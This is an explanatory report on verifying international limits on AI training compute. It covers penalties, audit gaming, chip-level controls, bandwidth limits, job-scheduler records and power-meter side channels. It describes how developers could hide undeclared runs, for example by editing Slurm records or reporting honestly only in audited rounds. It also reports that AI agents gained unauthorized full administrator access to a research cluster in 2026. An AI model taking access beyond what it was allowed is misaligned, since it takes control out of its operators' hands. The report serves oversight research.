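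SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, a $900 million fine would bring the whistleblower at least $90 million. A $1 million fine would bring at most $300,000, which might be far less than the value of the shares an AI engineer would risk losing. Larger penalties can therefore raise the chance of detection if whistleblowers receive a share.

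### Whether certainty or severity deters more

In the deterrence condition, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But research on crime gives little support for using enormous fines to make up for a shortage of inspectors. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening prison sentences that are already long seems to add little.

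Most of those studies concern individuals who commit ordinary crimes, often on impulse. A company planning a training run has lawyers who can calculate an expected fine, so the severity of the penalty may matter more to it. Evidence from taxes is closer to declarations of training runs. Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in a 2011 experiment. People hid almost none of the income that employers or banks also reported, but they hid a substantial share of the income that no one else reported. Letters warning of an audit made people declare more. The experiment did not vary the size of the penalty, but it suggests that records kept by others deter false declarations as well as helping to detect them.

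Very large fines also have practical limits, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and officials may hesitate to bankrupt a major employer over a missing entry in a declaration. For AI, a $1 million cap seems too low at any level of detection. But once penalties are well above the likely gain from a violation, spending money on inspectors and informants will probably deter more violations than raising the fine further.

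### How companies respond to audits

Companies also adapt to how a regulator looks for violations. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this as a game over 12 reporting rounds. The auditor first commits to a policy, and the company then chooses what to report. The paper's example is a measure of how fairly an AI system treats people, but incomplete reports pose a similar problem.

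In each round, the company reports a value m̂ based on n people, and the auditor compares it with the true value m. If the auditor allows only for random error, it flags the report when:

|m̂ − m| > 1.96 × √(m̂(1 − m̂) / n)

At a reported value of 0.5, the allowed error is about 0.03 for a sample of 1,000 people and 0.10 for a sample of 100. A company that overstates the value by 0.05 would therefore fail the test with 1,000 people but pass with 100. One strategy is to report on the smaller sample whenever the true result is bad. Burnat and Davidson find that this hides harm from the regulator without reducing it. In response, the auditor can treat any sample below 500 as a violation.

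In another strategy, the company learns which rounds the auditor will check, tells the truth in those, and overstates its results in the rest. This defeats every audit policy with a known schedule, including the one with a minimum sample. If the auditor keeps the schedule secret, the company is no longer guaranteed to pass.

For training runs, the equivalent of a smaller sample is a declaration that covers fewer chips. The regulator can counter this by using outside records to establish the number of chips, as it would for compute accounting. The simulated companies follow set strategies instead of choosing the best response to each policy, so the results do not show that stricter audits lead companies to hide more. Stricter audits can still give them a reason to, however. If a regulator raises its chance of catching a shadow run from 20% to 80% but leaves its chance of catching an off-book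 cluster at 10%, a developer that still wants to cheat has more reason to build the cluster. To prevent this, penalties for undeclared chips would have to be high enough to offset the lower chance of finding them.

### States, decisive leads and irreversible harm

The deterrence condition assumes that someone can impose the penalty. Nobody can fine a major power the way a regulator can fine a company, and a government that wants a secret model can shield the company that trains it. Even within the United States, California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

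The condition also fails when the gain is large enough. Suppose a company believes that a hidden run has a 5% chance of giving it a decisive lead worth $100 billion. The expected gain is $5 billion, so a $900 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the regulator could also delete the model before the company benefited, it would need to catch about 85% of such runs to deter the company. That is possible, but penalties were supposed to make a level of assurance close to this unnecessary.

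No fine can undo irreversible harm. To deter a developer, a fine has to outweigh the developer's gain, which may be tiny compared with the damage to everyone else. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". For a danger like that, deterring nine developers out of ten may not be enough.

Supporters answer that treaties work without fines. If one state catches another cheating, it can resume its own training, impose sanctions or cut off chip supplies. A state that values its rival's restraint therefore has something to lose, so p × F > G still applies, with F standing for these losses. The threat of these losses deters cheating only if a state expects its rival to find out before the hidden run produces a lasting advantage. The 14 years between the biological weapons treaty and Pasechnik's defection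 would be far too long.

They can also point out that the offense is the failure to declare, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for harm. If developers must declare a run before it starts, an insider can report an undeclared run on its first day, and the authorities can stop it before it finishes. If no penalty would deter a developer, stopping the run depends on whether someone reports it in time and whether the authorities have the power to shut down the machines.

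## The case for restricting the chips themselves

The approaches described so far leave a developer able to carry out a secret training run, and rely on detecting it, deterring it or making the resulting model hard to sell. Supporters of restricting the chips argue that if nobody can show that a set of chips was not used for a secret training run, the chips should be made unable to carry one out.

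In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe two ways to show that chips are not carrying out a large training run: showing that they are incapable of one, or showing that they are capable but were doing something else. Compute accounting uses the second method, so it needs evidence about nearly every chip-hour. Showing that the chips are incapable requires evidence only about the equipment. For example, if a group of 128 chips cannot exchange data with other chips fast enough to train with them, the group cannot be part of a larger run, even if the developer's job records are incomplete.

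The mildest proposals would have chips record their computations or block some of them. Stricter ones would divide chips into small groups with slow outside connections, and the strictest would switch chips off and have inspectors confirm that they are off.

### Chips that record or refuse work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and everything outside it, and can read all the data and instructions that pass. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to break in, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign reports, and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

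In the milder version, the processor only keeps records. Processors on many chips could combine their records to show that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also show that no run on a particular set of chips had ever exceeded a threshold, which would prove completeness, but only for those chips.

In the stricter version, the chip also enforces rules. It might block jobs above a certain size unless a current license is in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months.

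Licenses that expire would give owners a reason to keep their chips reporting. The regulator would renew a chip's license only after receiving a satisfactory record, so a chip that stopped reporting would soon become unusable. Scher and Thiergart suggest making renewal depend on whether snapshots of the chip's memory match the jobs its owner declared. They add that sufficiently secure chips would enforce the rules wherever they were, so the verifier would not need to locate them.

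Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard a treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip is not the obstacle. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about fitting a secure processor and enclosure around existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years.

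Current controls mostly concern where chips are. Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its location-checking software, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips. The chip industry's trade association called this "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Tracking could help keep a chip registry accurate, but it would not limit what the chips can do.

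### Small groups with slow connections

The second form of restriction works on chips that already exist, because it changes the cables and network equipment around them. It relies on a difference between training a model and running one. When several groups of chips train one model together, the usual method repeats these steps:

1. Each group holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data.
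2. Each group calculates an update, which is a small change to every parameter.
3. The groups exchange their updates and average them.
4. Every group applies the average to its copy and begins the next step.

A slow link stalls the third step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of updates comes to 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 trillion bits. The time it takes to cross a link is:

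time = 6.4 × 10^12 bits / link speed in bits per second

Training takes many such exchanges. The last column assumes 100,000 of them and counts only the time spent sending updates:

| Speed of link | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s (gigabits per second) | 16 seconds | 19 days |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | 20 years |
| 1 Mb/s (megabit per second) | 74 days | 20,000 years |

Many inference jobs could still run under the same limit. Once a group of chips has the model in memory, only the users' requests and the model's answers have to cross the link, and text takes up very little data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, would take in 40,000 tokens per second when reading requests at full speed. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second. Training the same model in groups of 128 chips would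 require each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times as much.

This gap leaves room for a strict limit. Scher and Thiergart assume that better methods could reduce the communication needed for training by a factor of 10,000, then set an illustrative limit about 100 times lower still, at 1 Mb/s. They also check the limit against training that splits the model's layers among groups, with each group passing intermediate results to the next. Even assuming hundredfold compression, the limit would hold this training to about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Llama.

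Inspectors could verify the limit by examining the cables and switches and watching them with cameras. They would also have to rule out hidden radio links, perhaps by shielding each group. They would not need to see the developer's code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart think all this would be feasible within two years.

Loading the Llama model into memory over a 1 Mb/s link would take about 75 days. The developer would therefore occasionally need a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours, and the verifier would need assurance that the developer used it only for permitted transfers.

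The limit also does not prevent training that fits inside one group. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 23 days to reach 10^23. Slow connections can therefore rule out a large shadow run but not a modest unlogged continuation. To prevent that, the verifier would need smaller groups or some check on what each group was doing.

### The draft treaty

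Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, combined these measures in a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

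Inside those facilities, the treaty's technical body could use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-execution. It could also limit the chips' speed, the bandwidth between them, or the numerical precision of their calculations. If the body judged these methods unable to give sufficient assurance, Article VII would require that "AI hardware must be powered off", with inspectors or other approved means continually confirming that it stayed off.

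Under compute accounting, a verifier who finds unexplained chip hours has to investigate them or accept the risk of an undeclared training run. Article VII of the draft treaty shifts the burden to the owner, who loses the use of the chips until the verifier is satisfied. A developer that wants to keep serving customers therefore has a strong reason to make its work easy to verify.

The treaty's low threshold would make bandwidth limits harder to rely on. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, using a faster, less precise number format at 50% utilization, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A group of 128 would take about three months. Groups as large as Scher and Thiergart suggest would therefore need further monitoring under this treaty, even if their outside connections were perfectly secure.

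The drafters considered destroying all AI chips, which would give other countries more time to respond if one country broke the treaty. They chose monitoring because it preserves the benefits of existing models. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Verified shutdown

Switching chips off needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could arrange it in less than a year. Inspectors could check that all the chips in a building were off by monitoring its power supply, backup generators and heat. If only some of the chips had to stop, the operator could take them out of their racks and leave them where cameras could see them.

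Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect shutdown to remain reliable even if every subtler method fails, because the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. Of the eight proposals for international agreements they compared, five included limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay in sending data), four included kill switches and three included offline licenses.

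Shutdown is also the most expensive option. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes it as a last resort that would eliminate the economic benefits of running existing models. If a developer could rent out its chips for $2 an hour each, switching off 100,000 of them for 90 days would cost it $432 million in lost rent. The shutdown would also harm hospitals, businesses and others that depended on those chips.

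### Objections and replies

These restrictions would mostly burden people who never meant to train a large model. Bandwidth limits, for example, could prevent a group of chips from generating images or video, which involve far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most groups of chips could handle only text, while a few could have faster links and closer oversight. Critics may still doubt that such severe measures are necessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment.

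Rival states also have little reason to trust a control built into a chip by a company in the other's territory. The manufacturer might have hidden a way to bypass the control or spy on the user. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, monitoring the factories, and having experts from each side take sample devices apart to check that they match the design. Another option is to move the controls outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking. Slow cables and disconnected power supplies are even easier for both sides to inspect.

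Governments could also use remote controls as a political weapon. The draft treaty allows for chips that its Executive Council could disable remotely if nobody could verify compliance, and the council would begin with only the United States and China as members. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve any new rule, and point out that devices that only keep records would give governments no new power to coerce anyone.

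Requiring several approvals would make it harder to impose a bad rule, but it might not prevent the chips from being cut off. If chips stop working without a regular update and every state has to sign it, any one state could disable them by refusing. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which could protect some uses from such a shutdown. Network limits have the opposite weakness, because a government that leaves the agreement can reconnect its chips.

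Changes in how developers train models could weaken the restrictions too. Training methods that need less communication would narrow the gap between training and inference that bandwidth limits depend on, and the draft treaty would restrict research into such methods. Scher and Thiergart also warn that most of the computation behind a new model might one day go into generating its training data. That work is inference, so chips with slow links could still do it.

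Some rules address dangers that come from inference itself. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. If such a model could do AI research, chips limited to inference could still help produce a more capable successor. Developers could screen requests for forbidden research, as many already do for other kinds of misuse. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that it would be very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything, so the completeness problem would arise here too.

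Chips already in use are a more immediate problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects them to run for years with few or no built-in guarantees, even if new chips have such guarantees. The draft treaty points out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so it remains even when old chips are a small share of the total. For declared chips, supporters can fall back on slow networks or a shutdown, neither of which needs new hardware. But inspectors cannot rewire or unplug chips they do not know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the other parts of an agreement do.

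## Do a cluster's job records list everything it ran?

Compute accounting begins with the developer's list of jobs, so it works only if that list covers everything the machines ran. Supporters think a verifier can get a nearly complete list by copying entries as the cluster creates them and comparing them with other measurements. People who would rather restrict the chips are more doubtful, because a cluster's operator also runs the software that keeps its records.

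### What a job scheduler records

A large cluster has many users who want its machines at the same time. Each user submits a job, which is a program and a request for resources, such as 128 machines for ten days. The job scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough machines are free, starts the program on them, and releases them when the program ends.

Slurm, a free scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use, can store an entry for every job in an accounting database. The manual from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes more than 100 fields. The table shows ten of them for an invented job:

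| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 481207 |
| User | asmith |
| Job name | eval-sweep-3 |
| Machines | node0001 to node0128 |
| Resources | 1,024 GPUs |
| Start | 3 October 2026, 08:00 |
| End | 13 October 2026, 08:00 |
| State | CANCELLED |
| Exit code | 0:15 |
| Restarts | 2 |

The scheduler assigned the job number and recorded the machines and times. Multiplying 1,024 GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) by 240 hours gives 245,760 chip-hours. If these were H100s at 40% utilization, they performed about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.5% of the EU's threshold.

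The job name suggests tests of finished models, but the user, asmith, chose it, and nothing else in the entry confirms it. The EU's guidelines exclude evaluation from a model's declared compute, so a false name could keep the whole job out of the total. An auditor might well ask why an evaluation needed 1,024 chips for ten days, but would have to examine the code, data and saved files to find out what the job did.

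The cancelled state means that the user or an administrator stopped the job. The exit code shows that the program ended because of signal 15, a standard request to stop, rather than its own error. A verifier should allow for the possibility that a cancelled job produced a usable model, because training programs save the weights as they go and researchers often stop a run once the model is good enough.

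The job restarted twice, so it ran three times. According to ManKier's *sacct*, a copy of one of Slurm's manuals, a search by job number normally returns only the most recent job with that number, so the verifier has to request all three runs to add up the hours. It should also check how the administrator has configured the database, because Slurm doesn't count GPUs by default, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for Slurm's accounting tool.

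### Kubernetes and company-built schedulers

Many AI companies use Kubernetes instead, which Google designed mainly for services that run continuously, such as websites. It places programs on machines and restarts them if they fail. It tracks what should be running now but doesn't keep a permanent history of what ran. By default, it deletes its event records after an hour. A company that wants a job history like Slurm's has to add software that copies the records elsewhere. Kubernetes can log the requests that users and programs send it, but an administrator has to turn this on and choose which requests to record.

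Some companies run a second scheduler on top of Kubernetes. The Kubernetes records might then show a single service that holds 1,000 machines for three months, while the second scheduler schedules hundreds of experiments on them. The verifier would need both schedulers' records.

The largest companies build their own schedulers. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa et al., 2015) describes Google's, which stores all job submissions and events along with each task's resource use. Google uses this data to charge its internal teams. This makes the records more accurate, because a team has a reason to dispute hours it didn't use. Charging helps less if everyone who sees the charge wants to keep the project secret. A private system is also harder for outsiders to check than Slurm, whose code and manuals are public.

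Companies seem to have most of the data already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says it is relatively straightforward for a company to track how it divides its compute among uses.

### What the records can miss

Slurm records only the jobs that users start through it. A program that someone starts directly on a machine uses chip time without creating an entry. Administrators need direct access for repairs, so operators can't simply remove it. Some clusters automatically stop programs that don't belong to a current job, but administrators control that safeguard too.

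Administrators also take machines out of the normal queue for legitimate reasons. They can reserve some for particular users, and Slurm logs when a machine goes out of service, why, and who took it out. An entry such as "testing new racks" accounts for the absence of ordinary jobs but doesn't show what ran instead. Engineers test new machines with heavy workloads, and a training program makes a good test, so heavy activity on a reserved machine is not suspicious in itself.

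One entry in a job log can cover many experiments. If a researcher books 64 machines for a month and starts a new experiment every few hours, the log has one entry for a couple of hundred experiments. A long training run can also take up several entries, because someone resubmits it as a new job if it reaches its time limit or loses a machine. Unless the developer links these entries, a verifier could mistake one large run for dozens of small ones.

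Administrators can also change the records. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, an account with operator privileges can modify or remove any object in the database. An administrator can change the resources listed for a finished job, and the manual warns that "the original value will be lost afterwards". Slurm can also delete old records automatically or run without storing job records.

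A gap in the log is a reason to ask questions, but not proof of cheating, because some losses are accidental. If the database is down for long enough, Slurm starts dropping the entries waiting to go into it. Sometimes an entry stays open by mistake after its job has ended, and the standard repair usually sets the end time equal to the start time. A job that ran for days could then appear to have used no chip-hours.

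### Cryptocurrency mining on research computers

Research centers have repeatedly found unauthorized work on their machines, usually cryptocurrency mining, which turns computing time directly into money. These cases are useful because the operators wanted to know about the hidden work.

In January 2018, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor to archive data and support software. He used his access to mine about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency on the agency's supercomputers, which cost CSIRO at least A$76,000. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), CSIRO called in investigators after it detected that its systems were seriously impaired. Police searched the man's home that March.

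A researcher in the United States used more than $150,000 of supercomputer time at two universities, on machines funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The NSF Office of Inspector General described the case in March 2014 but didn't explain how either university first noticed. The researcher said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorized any tests. If a log had labeled the jobs as tests, an auditor could easily have accepted that explanation. The bitcoin later sold at auction, which returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. In a similar case at Harvard, someone set up a mining operation for another currency, dogecoin, on the Odyssey cluster, and the university withdrew that person's access, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused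 for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* reported.

In May 2020, outsiders broke into supercomputers across Europe. EGI (2020), a federation that provides computing to European researchers, said the attackers had installed cryptocurrency-mining software in some cases. Its security team found that they used stolen login credentials to move between sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The University of Bath's first warning came from outside, and the timeline of its response in Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* opens with a forwarded email about problems at ARCHER, a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident involved mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

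In a smaller case, mining software used all the processor capacity of a laboratory computer at the University of California, Riverside, for about two days. Pooyan noticed the heavy load but at first mistook it for an ordinary memory problem (*Malware incident*, 2024).

None of these sources reports that an audit of job records exposed the miners. In the sources that explain how the miners were found, someone noticed a slow or busy machine or heard from another site. Nobody knows how many miners went undetected, because only discovered cases become public.

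The mining also used far less computing time than a large training run would. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about $14 million of computing time, more than 90 times as much as in the NSF case. Few operators would overlook a run that size on their own machines, but an operator that is hiding the run has no reason to report the slowdown.

AI agents can also use a cluster without authorization, so even an honest operator may not know everything its machines ran. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July 2026, and that staff uncovered their activity after a security alert on July 19. Dean and Larsen mention a related risk for their proposed disclosures, that employees might conspire without the knowledge of the company's leaders.

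### Copying entries as they appear

If a verifier receives a year's log all at once, it can't tell whether someone edited the log the day before. To prevent this, the scheduler can send each entry to the verifier immediately, together with the hash of the previous entry. For an ordinary job, this would work as follows:

1. When a user submits the job, the scheduler gives it the next number and sends the verifier the number, the user and the request.
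2. When the job starts, the scheduler sends the time and the list of machines.
3. When the job ends, the scheduler sends the time, the state and the exit code.
4. Every few minutes, the scheduler also sends the current state of every machine, even if nothing has changed.

The verifier keeps its own copy of the job records. If the developer later alters the entry for job 481207, the two copies no longer match. If the entry for job 481209 arrives but the one for 481208 never does, the verifier can see the gap almost at once. Spotting gaps this way only works if the numbers run without a break and cover jobs that users cancel before they start. Slurm's job numbers can start again after a reset, so the same number may refer to two different jobs. Each reset would need its own entry and explanation.

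The regular reports on every machine contribute the most to completeness, because without them a developer could hide work by sending nothing. The developer must instead report, for example, that machine 212 was idle at 03:00, before it knows which machines and hours the auditor will examine. Measurements can then contradict that report. The reports also let the verifier distinguish an idle cluster from a broken connection.

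A fleet of 100,000 chips, with eight in each machine, has 12,500 machines. If each machine sends 100 bytes every five minutes, the total is only about 360 megabytes a day. Secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because user and job names can reveal a company's research plans. The developer could send only hashes at first and later disclose the entries that the auditor selects.

But if someone modifies the scheduler so that certain jobs never receive a number, the verifier will see an unbroken sequence. Hardware attestation could provide evidence that the cluster runs an approved version of the scheduler. It would not by itself show that every program on the machines went through that scheduler.

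### Comparing the log with other measurements

A busy machine leaves traces outside the scheduler. Most servers contain a small management computer that records temperatures, power and faults. Storage systems count the data that machines write, and network switches count the data that passes through each port. If the scheduler's log lists a machine as idle while the management computer's readings show every H100 drawing close to its 700-watt limit, either the log or the readings must be wrong.

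Counts of data written to storage are especially useful for detecting training. A long run regularly saves its state so that it can recover after a crash. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the weights and optimizer state might take 10 bytes per parameter, or 4 terabytes per saved copy. Saving a copy every hour for 30 days would write about 2.9 petabytes. Deleting old copies would free space but would not lower the count of data written. Answering users' requests normally writes much less.

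These comparisons are worth more when someone other than the cluster's administrator controls the second record:

| Trace | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Energy and disk use in Slurm's database | The administrator who controls the job records |
| Machine health readings | The developer's hardware staff, or the cloud host |
| Storage and network counts | The developer's storage and network staff, or the cloud host |
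| Repairs and replacements | The developer, with copies at the manufacturer |
| The building's electricity meter | The utility |

Slurm's own figures for energy and disk use add little, because an administrator with direct access to the database could change them along with the job records. At a small company, the same person may control the first three traces in the table. At a large one, different teams usually run the machines, storage and network, so falsifying the records consistently would take more people, any of whom might report it. But they all still work for the developer. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud host can supply the readings, which makes them much better evidence. Sensors that belong to the verifier would be better still.

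### How much idle and failed time is normal

An honest operator's logs also show idle time and failed jobs, so a verifier needs to know how much of each is normal. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., Meta, 2024) reports that, over 11 months, jobs occupied an average of 83% of one Slurm cluster and 85% of another. About 60% of jobs finished normally, and 24% failed.

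Unoccupied time is harder to check because it has no job entry. On 100,000 H100s over 90 days, 15% of capacity is enough for about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, more than four times the EU's threshold. A developer could therefore report an ordinary amount of idle time and still have enough compute for a large undeclared run. Published averages can't show whether the chips were idle, so the verifier needs readings from the particular machines and hours.

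Failed and stopped jobs do have entries, and they can account for a large share of the work. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), Jeon and colleagues found that jobs that failed or that users stopped took up about 55% of the chip time on a Microsoft cluster. A verifier that wrote off all such jobs as losses would ignore more than half of that cluster's work, including any useful weights the jobs had saved.

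Published rates are more helpful for crashes during a training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, there were 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. On average, the run was interrupted every 2.8 hours and lost at most about 17 minutes each time. If another developer with similar machines claimed to lose six hours to every crash, the verifier would have good reason to doubt it. Even Meta's modest losses may have added up to as much as 2.1 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization.

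### What a verifier could conclude

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s hands over a log for 90 days. The log attributes 80% of the chip-hours to jobs, 5% to repairs and testing, and 15% to idle time. If the job entries are true, auditors can tell how much chip time the listed jobs used, but not whether the chips did anything else. At 40% utilization, the chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared computation in the other 20% of the chip-hours. Copying the log live would stop the developer from rewriting it once auditors began to ask questions, but would not reduce that 20%.

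Now suppose health readings show the chips at idle power for all but 1% of the total chip-hours outside the listed jobs. That 1% could supply only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a run at the EU's threshold. If a cloud host kept the readings, the verifier could be fairly confident that no such run took place there. If the developer kept them, the same conclusion would depend on several of its teams being honest.

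Even perfect readings for the 80% that jobs filled would show only that the chips were busy. To find out whether eval-sweep-3 was really an evaluation, the verifier would still have to rerun part of it or inspect the files it saved.

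## Can outside measurements reveal hidden work in a declared data center?

A verifier can avoid relying on the developer's teams or a cloud host by installing its own sensors. A cluster's operator controls the software that reports each chip's state, so the operator could send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that better analysis cannot fix this. A meter clamped around a power cable does not depend on the operator's software. To change what the meter measures, the operator has to change what the chips do or what lies between them and the meter.

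Outside sensors could help answer two questions about a job like eval-sweep-3. One is how much computing the chips did, which would show whether there was room for an undeclared run as well. The other is what kind of computing it was, since an evaluation should not look like training. So far, power measurements seem to be poor evidence of the amount and much better evidence of the kind. (Satellite and infrared images can show that a building is in use, but not what its chips are computing.)

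### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies so widely that it is hard to count operations from a power meter reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100, the generation of chip before the H100. The number format matters most. An operation on 32-bit numbers took more than 13 times as much energy as one on 8-bit numbers. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of nearly two. Voltage changes it by an estimated factor of 1.5, but the researchers could not control voltage on their machine.

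A chip that spends 300 watts on computing could therefore be doing 15 trillion operations a second or 380 trillion. A power meter would give the same reading in both cases.

Kimpson and colleagues derived a formula for the most hidden computing that a power reading would fail to rule out. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really took place. Two limits apply, and the smaller one decides:

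β = min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C), (1 − h) × γ ]

- **β** is the hidden work, as a fraction of C.
- **C** is the number of operations the chip could do in the period at top speed, in the number format of the declared work.
- **h** is the declared work, as a fraction of C.
- **r_high** and **r_low** are the highest and lowest plausible energy per operation for the declared work.
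- **r_hidden** is the lowest energy per operation that hidden work could have.
- **ΔE** is the uncertainty about the energy that went to anything other than computing.
- **γ** is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one.

The first expression is the energy limit. The verifier has to accept any energy total that the declared work could explain, including a total at the high end of the expected range. If the declared work used less energy than that total, the difference could have powered hidden work. The second expression is the limit on spare capacity. Hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

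On the A100, declared work in 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The cheapest hidden work, in 8-bit numbers, took 0.51, and the chip's top speed for it is twice as high. Power for purposes other than computing was uncertain by 41 watts, which adds 0.26 to the energy limit. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the two limits are equal:

energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

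spare capacity: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

This is the worst case, because more declared work would leave less spare capacity and less declared work would leave less unexplained energy. The reading therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which are faster. Kimpson and colleagues think that anyone training a leading model in secret would very probably use 16-bit numbers, which would lower the worst case to 66%.

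The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favors the cheat at once. To find out how much work could actually be hidden, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one containing extra work. The most successful pair hid 41% of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format lies between 41% and 116%.

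A verifier that knows more can lower the upper figure. Kimpson and colleagues added restrictions one at a time, each on top of those before it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not ruled out, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as two sample pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
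| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 0.059 |

No verifier could achieve the bound in the last row today. Rerunning the declared work is informative only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the developer's chip, because voltage changes with clock speed. Verifiers do not yet have a reliable way to observe clock speed from outside, and without it the bound stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's machines closely match the developer's. With a larger mismatch, such as between chips from different makers, it would be about 0.54. The third row assumes that no useful work takes less energy than the two samples, but a cheat might find some that does.

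Nobody has shown that the 0.059 fraction applies to a large cluster, but if it applied to the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the hidden work could reach 4.5 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the EU's threshold. The measurements came from single A100s and used the chips' own energy counters. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and losses in power conversion, which would weaken the bound. Kimpson and colleagues do not yet have a version of the formula for many chips behind one meter.

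### Signs of training in a chip's own readings

Training differs from other work in how its power use changes from moment to moment, which total energy doesn't show. Inference consists of forward passes, in which a model computes an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the change to each parameter, and an update, which applies it. When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second.

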